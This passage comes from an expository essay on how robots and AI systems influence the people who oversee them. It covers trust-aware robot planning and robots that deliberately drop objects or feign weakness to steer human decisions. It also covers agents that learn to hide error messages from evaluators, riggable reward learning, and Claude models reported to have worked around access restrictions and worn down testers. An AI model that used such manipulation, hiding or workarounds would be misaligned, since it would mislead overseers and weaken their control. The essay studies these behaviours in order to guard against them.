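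A plan with up to fourteen runs that stops at the second harm does better. A grasp with a 10% harm rate would then pass 58% of the time, and one with a 30% rate would still pass less than 5% of the time. The extra runs can cause a second accident, so this plan suits trials where an accident means a dropped box. If an accident could injure somebody, the trial should stop at the first sign of trouble, even though it will reject some safe actions.

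### A trial that overturned official caution

Parents and doctors once faced a similar problem with peanuts. According to *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*, official guidance in 1998 was that infants with a family history of allergy should avoid peanuts until age three. Families who followed this advice could not find out what would have happened if their children had eaten peanuts earlier.

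The first clue came from data on children in another country. In *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*, Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues (2015) cite their earlier finding that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in the United Kingdom as among Israeli children of similar ancestry. Israeli babies usually started eating peanut foods at about seven months, while British babies usually had none in their first year. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison could suggest that early exposure protects children but couldn't prove it.

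Du Toit and colleagues therefore ran the LEAP (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy) trial. They began enrolling infants in December 2006, before the authorities withdrew the advice in 2008. An ethics committee approved the trial, parents gave written consent, and an independent board monitored safety.

The infants were between 4 and 11 months old and had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both, which put them at high risk. Each had a skin-prick test, in which a raised bump, or wheal, indicates sensitivity to peanut. *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* reports that the researchers excluded 76 infants with wheals larger than 4 mm. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* explains that the researchers considered them too likely to have a serious reaction.

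The researchers randomly assigned the other 640 to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until the age of five. Infants in the eating group had their first dose under supervision. Those with no wheal received 2 grams of peanut protein in a single dose, while those with a small wheal received increasing doses up to a total of 3.9 grams. Seven infants reacted, mostly with skin symptoms, and the researchers told their parents not to feed them peanut. The others went on to eat at least 6 grams a week. Staff telephoned the families every week until the child's first birthday and less often after that.

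At the age of five, nearly all the children took a supervised peanut test, so the researchers learned the outcome for those who had avoided peanuts as well as for those who had eaten them:

| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five after avoiding peanut | Allergic at five after eating peanut |
|---|---|---|
| No wheal | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Wheal of 1–4 mm | 35.3% | 10.6% |

For both groups together, the figures were 17.2% and 3.2%, according to *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*. The eating group still included the seven infants who had reacted to their first dose, so the result doesn't come from leaving them out. No child died, and rates of serious adverse events didn't differ significantly between the groups. Children who ate peanut had slightly more health problems overall, mainly mild or moderate ones such as colds and hives.

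The final test carried some risk too. Of the 57 children who reacted to it, 9 needed an injection of adrenaline. Most of the 57 came from the group that had avoided peanuts.

Avoiding peanuts not only hid the evidence but also made children more likely to become allergic, so cautious parents could see their fears come true. A warehouse veto, by contrast, doesn't change the bracket. The protection from eating peanut early also seems to last. *Early Introduction of Allergenic Foods and the Prevention of Food Allergy* describes a follow-up in which the children who had eaten peanut then avoided it for a year and were still 74% less likely to be allergic than those who had avoided it all along.

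Official advice then reversed. The consensus communication recommended giving peanut to high-risk infants between 4 and 11 months old in countries where the allergy is common. In 2017 a panel sponsored by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had helped fund the trial, recommended starting as early as 4 to 6 months for infants with severe eczema or an egg allergy. The panel also advised doctors to consider allergy testing first, which was sensible because LEAP had excluded the infants with the strongest skin reactions.

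## Helping the overseer update without manipulation

Unlike the parents in the peanut trial, a warehouse operator usually has no ethics committee or independent safety board, and learns about a robot mostly from what it proposes, the order of its proposals, and what its reports contain. The robot's proposals and reports can correct the operator's false beliefs, but they can also get the operator's approval without providing any better reason to approve.

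### A robot that moved the bottles first

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people clear a table together with a robot arm. On the table were three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person could leave it alone or step in and pick up the object themselves. Each outcome earned the team points:

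| | Bottle | Can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who puts the robot's chance of success at s expects 3s − 9(1 − s), or 12s − 9, from letting it take the glass, so stepping in makes sense if s is below 75%. For the can, the threshold is 67%, and a failure with a bottle loses nothing. The robot could handle every object, but inexperienced participants stopped it from taking the glass because they were afraid the glass would fall and break.

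To model trust, the researchers used data from 222 people online who watched videos of the robot. For each object, they chose whether to step in, saw the result, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Trust rose after they watched the robot succeed and fell after they watched it fail. When they stepped in, which, like a veto, kept them from seeing the robot succeed, trust stayed flat or fell slightly.

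Chen and colleagues then built a robot that planned around trust. It never saw the ratings, but estimated a person's trust from what had happened so far. It moved the bottles first and left the glass until last. A comparison robot ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first, so it began with the glass. People stepped in less often with the robot that planned around trust:

| Experiment | Participants | Fall in interventions on the can | Fall in interventions on the glass |
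|---|---|---|---|
| Online videos | 201 | 54% | 31% |
| Real robot | 20 | 100% | 71% |

Team scores were significantly higher in both experiments. The second had only ten people per robot, and each person encountered the glass once, so a 71% fall could mean a drop from seven people to two.

Average trust over the whole task didn't differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so people who let the comparison robot take the glass at the start came to trust it much more. The planning robot's advantage may therefore lie mainly in reaching for the glass after trust had grown, whereas the comparison robot reached for it when trust was at its lowest.

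Both robots always succeeded, so every intervention was a mistake. Anything that discouraged people from intervening would have improved the score, even if it gave them no good reason to hold back.

### What a bottle shows about a glass

Suppose a participant thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot can lift a wine glass, and assumes it will break the glass if it can't. Letting the robot try has an expected value of 12 × 0.5 − 9 = −3, so the participant should step in. Now the robot moves three bottles without dropping any.

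If a robot that breaks glasses also drops half of all bottles, it had only a one-in-eight chance of moving all three. The participant should then raise their estimate for the glass to 8/9, or 89%, and let the robot try. But if the only likely fault is a grip that is too hard for thin glass but fine for bottles, both kinds of robot would have moved all three, and the estimate should stay at 50%. A participant who lets the robot take the glass anyway is acting on a feeling about the robot that its success with the bottles doesn't justify.

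The experiment can't separate these two cases. The model uses a single number for trust in the whole robot, so in the model any success with a bottle also makes people more confident about the glass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that separate numbers for the robot's different functions might be more accurate. A better demonstration would use a plastic goblet, which has the shape that worries people but doesn't shatter.

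Later work shows that trust can also respond to behaviour that contains almost no evidence. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had 11 students supervise a simulated robot that collected items from shelves, while also tracking a moving ball on a second screen. The robot sometimes asked the student to take over. These were the average trust ratings on an 11-point scale:

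| What had just happened | Average trust |
|---|---|
| The robot succeeded | 7.37 |
| The robot asked for help | 7.03 |
| The robot failed | 6.60 |
| The student interrupted the robot | 6.17 |

The averages alone don't show what caused what, because people tend to interrupt a robot they already distrust. Mangalindan and Srivastava therefore fitted an equation that accounts for earlier trust. In this equation, a request for help on a difficult pick raises trust if it is below 6.5 and lowers it slightly if it is above. They conclude that asking for help can repair trust.

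However, the robot asked at random, in 30% of the difficult picks and 10% of the easy ones. Its requests gave the students no information about whether it would have failed at a given pick, beyond the difficulty they could already see. A robot that asked when it was likely to fail would deserve the extra trust, but as far as these data show, a robot that only appeared modest could gain it too.

### Failing on purpose

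Chen and colleagues also used the trust model to compute plans for a robot with a 90% chance of breaking the glass, though they didn't test these plans on people. The planner now had the robot reach for the glass first, because people are most likely to step in at the start.

They then allowed the robot to fail deliberately and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. In the new plan, the robot moved toward the can first to test the person's trust. If the person stepped in, the robot treated their trust as low. If the person let it proceed, the robot dropped the bottles on purpose to make the person more suspicious before reaching for the glass.

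Letting the robot try the glass has an expected value of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, while deliberately dropping three bottles loses only 0.9. Dropping the bottles is therefore worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to protect the glass.

Another plan, designed to maximise trust, also began with the glass. One reason was that a person who steps in never sees the robot fail. The intervention hides evidence of a real danger, and the robot keeps trust it doesn't deserve. This plan scored −1.65 on average over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.36 for the plan with deliberate failures.

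Deliberate failure leads the person to the right decision about the glass by giving them a false belief about bottles. Chen and colleagues point out that their arm couldn't speak. A robot that could speak would only need to tell the person that it would probably break the glass.

Informing someone means giving them evidence that would have looked different if the facts were different, and leaving the conclusion to them. Steering means choosing what they see for its effect on their decision. When a robot tries to get a veto lifted, the operator can ask whether the robot would have shown them the same thing if the shelf had been unsound. Dropped bottles fail this kind of test, because the robot could have moved them. Moving the bottles first is harder to classify. In the computed plans, the robot started with the bottles only when it could lift the glass, so the order would have informed someone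 who knew how the planner worked, but the participants didn't know.

The robot in these plans had the same goal as the person. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, study robots whose goals differ from the person's. In their example, a robot and a person are setting a table, and each prefers that the other carry the plates. The robot can carry two plates at once but brings only one, so that a trusting person will conclude that carrying is hard for it and fetch the rest. In one computed case, this trick raises the robot's score from 2.4 to 2.8 and lowers the person's from 4 to 2.

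They also had ten volunteers balance a simulated pendulum with a robot. The robot was rewarded both for keeping the pendulum upright and for keeping the person involved. In some trials, it deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start. The volunteers then did more of the work, and the pendulum stayed upright for less time. Their agreement that the robot was trying to keep it upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Yet they felt they understood its objective about as well as before (5.05 compared with 5.45, not a significant difference). An overseer's confidence that they understand a robot is therefore poor evidence that it has not misled them.

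### Warnings and assurances

A robot that can communicate may still not be believed. In Tong's warehouse, the robot can ask the operator before acting, at a cost of 100. Suppose its sensors show a bad bracket while the operator puts the hazard at 0.30. If the operator treats the request as routine, their estimate stays at 0.30 and they let the retrieval go ahead. Since asking would change nothing, the robot does better not to ask, and the stack probably collapses.

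If both sides understand that the robot asks only about bad shelves, the same request raises the operator's estimate that the shelf is bad to 100%, whatever it was before, and the operator stops the retrieval. Tong concludes that designers should make such requests credible, or scarce enough to be informative. Even if the robot made the request for every bad shelf and 80% of sound ones, the operator's estimate would rise to 35%, just enough to justify stopping.

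An overcautious operator needs the opposite message, that the shelf is sound. Take the operator at 0.40, and suppose the robot calls every sound shelf sound but also makes this mistake about a share f of bad ones. If a bad shelf means an average loss of H, approving after the robot's assurance pays only if

f < 645/H

| Average loss from a bad shelf | Largest share of bad shelves that the robot may call sound |
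|---|---|
| 840 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 6.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.65% |

With the original payoffs, even a poor assurance is worth acting on. If the possible loss is 100,000, an assurance is worth acting on only if it is wrong about fewer than one bad shelf in 155. A warning, by contrast, can be less reliable as the possible loss grows, because believing a false one never loses more than the 430 from a good retrieval.

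To demonstrate an error rate below 0.65%, the robot would have to examine about 465 bad shelves without reporting any of them as sound, by the rule of three. A warehouse should not have that many, but an engineer could fit weakened brackets to test racks and check the robot's reports without running any retrievals.

Incentives add to the difficulty. Tong's robot and operator share a reward, so the robot gains nothing from a false report. The robot also always knows the shelf's condition. Under those assumptions, an overcautious operator would be easy to help. The robot warns about every bad shelf, so if it gave no warning, the operator's estimate would fall from 0.40 to zero.

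A company might reward its robot for completed retrievals. A warning could then lose the robot its reward, which makes the warning easier to believe. An assurance helps the robot earn the reward whether or not it is true, so the operator learns little from it. An honest robot with a broken sensor that always reads "sound" would give the same assurance.

### Learners that can push what they are taught

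A robot that learns its goals from an overseer has a further reason to influence the overseer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to maximise while trying to maximise it. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as their goal. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that their mother would say "banker" and their father would say "doctor", they can choose their goal by choosing which parent to ask.

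The paper calls a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change which reward it should expect to be taught, averaged over everything it considers possible, and unriggable otherwise. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. The child's question would meet this stricter condition if the parents always agreed, because asking either one would reveal the answer without changing it.

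An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward if it wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. With or without the swap, the chance that a white victory will earn the reward is one half, so the process is unriggable. But the program gains from the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

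Armstrong and colleagues ran the career example on a small grid, where the agent could visit either parent, collect money or pick up a stethoscope. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. When the agent knew that the mother would say "banker", it still asked her before taking the money, because only her actual answer settled its goal. It scored 9.5, when going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it asked neither. Without an answer, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it valued taking the money at 4.9, although doing so was worth −0.1 under the answer it had avoided.

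In the warehouse, the first agent is like a robot that takes its questions to the most lenient operator, and the second is like one that never asks about an action it expects the operator to reject. A robot that can talk to the operator might also make the operator less worried. If the robot learns its reward from approvals, it learns the same thing from a false argument as from a true one when both lead to the same approval.

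As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what would have happened without the agent's influence. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour could write the reward itself. If it were instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it would gain nothing by tampering with the envelope. They warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Learning from an overseer's vetoes is such a process.

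Applied carelessly, the remedy would preserve the false fear, because without the robot's influence the operator would still put the hazard at 0.40 and veto. The robot shouldn't be able to change how much the operator minds a toppled stack, but the operator's estimate of the risk from the bracket should change with the evidence. A learner therefore has to keep beliefs and values separate, for instance by asking what the operator would decide at stated odds. A better target would be the decision the operator would make after reading a mechanic's report that the robot had no part in. The robot could use a prediction of that decision to suggest an inspection, but not to override a veto.

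### Feedback from people who see only the log

Overseers can also teach a system to mislead them without anyone intending it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI models. People compare examples of a system's behaviour, and training favours the kind they prefer. Most theory assumes that these people see everything that happened.

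In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the second installation doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. An evaluator who considers hiding unlikely will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so the agent learns from training to hide errors.

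Lang and colleagues measure how far the evaluator's estimate is above or below the true value of what the agent did. Behaviour that increases either error is misleading, and behaviour that reduces either one is informing. They then define two faults by comparison with a better policy:

| Fault | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Deceptive inflation | Makes the evaluator overestimate it more, and so looks better |
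| Overjustification | Makes the evaluator underestimate it less, but does worse work as a result |

Suppose that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that training produces a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't. This policy provably has at least one of the two faults when compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it.

Overjustification is the greater danger with a suspicious overseer. In a second example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, but the evaluator suspects that an empty log means the agent skipped it. The agent learns to print a long report that the evaluator would rather not read. A robot with an overcautious operator might learn to stop at every shelf and display its force readings. Some displays may be worth the delay, but others would slow the warehouse only to make the robot look careful.

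Training works better if the learner knows what the evaluator believes after seeing each log. In four simulated tests, the standard method never found the best policy. A method that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed in the fourth, a version of the hidden-error example, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent has switched off error messages. The learner therefore can't tell from the evaluator's choices how much they would mind the agent doing this.

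They also note that appearance would match reality if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. No real overseer can do that, but an overseer can know in advance what a system will report and when, which makes a missing report easier to interpret.

### Working rules

When a robot disputes a veto, it should offer evidence that the operator can check without trusting the robot. For example, it could report the load that a bracket held that morning and name the mechanic who measured it, because the operator can't check a bare claim that the bracket is sound.

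The evidence should include unfavourable results. Suppose the operator allows 20 slow retrievals, which wobble half the time on a bad bracket and 10% of the time on a sound one. The robot then shows the operator three that didn't wobble. If these were the only runs, they would lower the operator's estimate that the bracket is bad from 40% to about 10%, enough for approval. But even a bad bracket is almost certain to produce at least three steady runs out of 20, so the robot's selection should leave the estimate at 40%. With the full record, the estimate would fall below 0.1% if 2 of the 20 runs wobbled and rise above 99.9% if 10 did. The operator should know how many runs there were before looking at any of them.

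A report should also state how uncertain its conclusions are and what the test could have missed. After 20 slow runs, the robot can give its estimate for the bracket, but it should add that slow runs may not show what happens at full speed.

Someone other than the robot should choose the test, because a robot that gains from approval has reason to pick the steadiest rack, just as the planner picked bottles. A mechanic could choose the racks or draw them at random. It also helps to ask the operator beforehand which result would change their mind. If they say only a test with something fragile would, there is no point in showing them more bottles.

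If training rewards the robot for its effect on the operator, it should reward the accuracy of the operator's belief rather than their approval. A reward for approval would make any belief below 34% equally good for the robot, and would give it just as strong an incentive to push the belief down whether it put the hazard at 10% or 50%. If the robot is instead penalised by the squared error of the operator's belief, it expects the lowest penalty when that belief matches its own. For a robot that puts the hazard at 10%, the expected penalty is 0.18 if the operator stays at 40%, 0.10 if the operator becomes certain that the shelf is sound, and 0.09 if the operator also arrives at 10%.

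If the operator vetoes a retrieval, nobody sees the outcome needed to calculate this reward's penalty. Applying the penalty only to approved retrievals would again give the robot an incentive to influence approvals. The warehouse could instead have a mechanic inspect a random sample of shelves, regardless of the operator's decisions. The robot might also create a true belief dishonestly, as the planner did when it dropped the bottles. Checking the operator's beliefs about several things, including what the robot can do easily, would make this harder to do undetected.

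Even an honest robot can misjudge a risk. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on an agent's own judgement. It describes the company's Claude models working around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when they shouldn't have, though the real-world impact was minimal.

The operator may look at all the evidence and still refuse. They may mind a collapse more than the robot's model allows for, or know something about the rack that its sensors don't detect. The robot should then leave the shelf alone, and should not look for a more lenient operator or keep repeating its request. Repetition can wear people down, as it apparently did with the testers of Claude Code. The robot should raise the matter again only with new evidence or at a review the operator has agreed to. Until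 then, the log can record the disagreement, the evidence on both sides and the likely losses from the veto.
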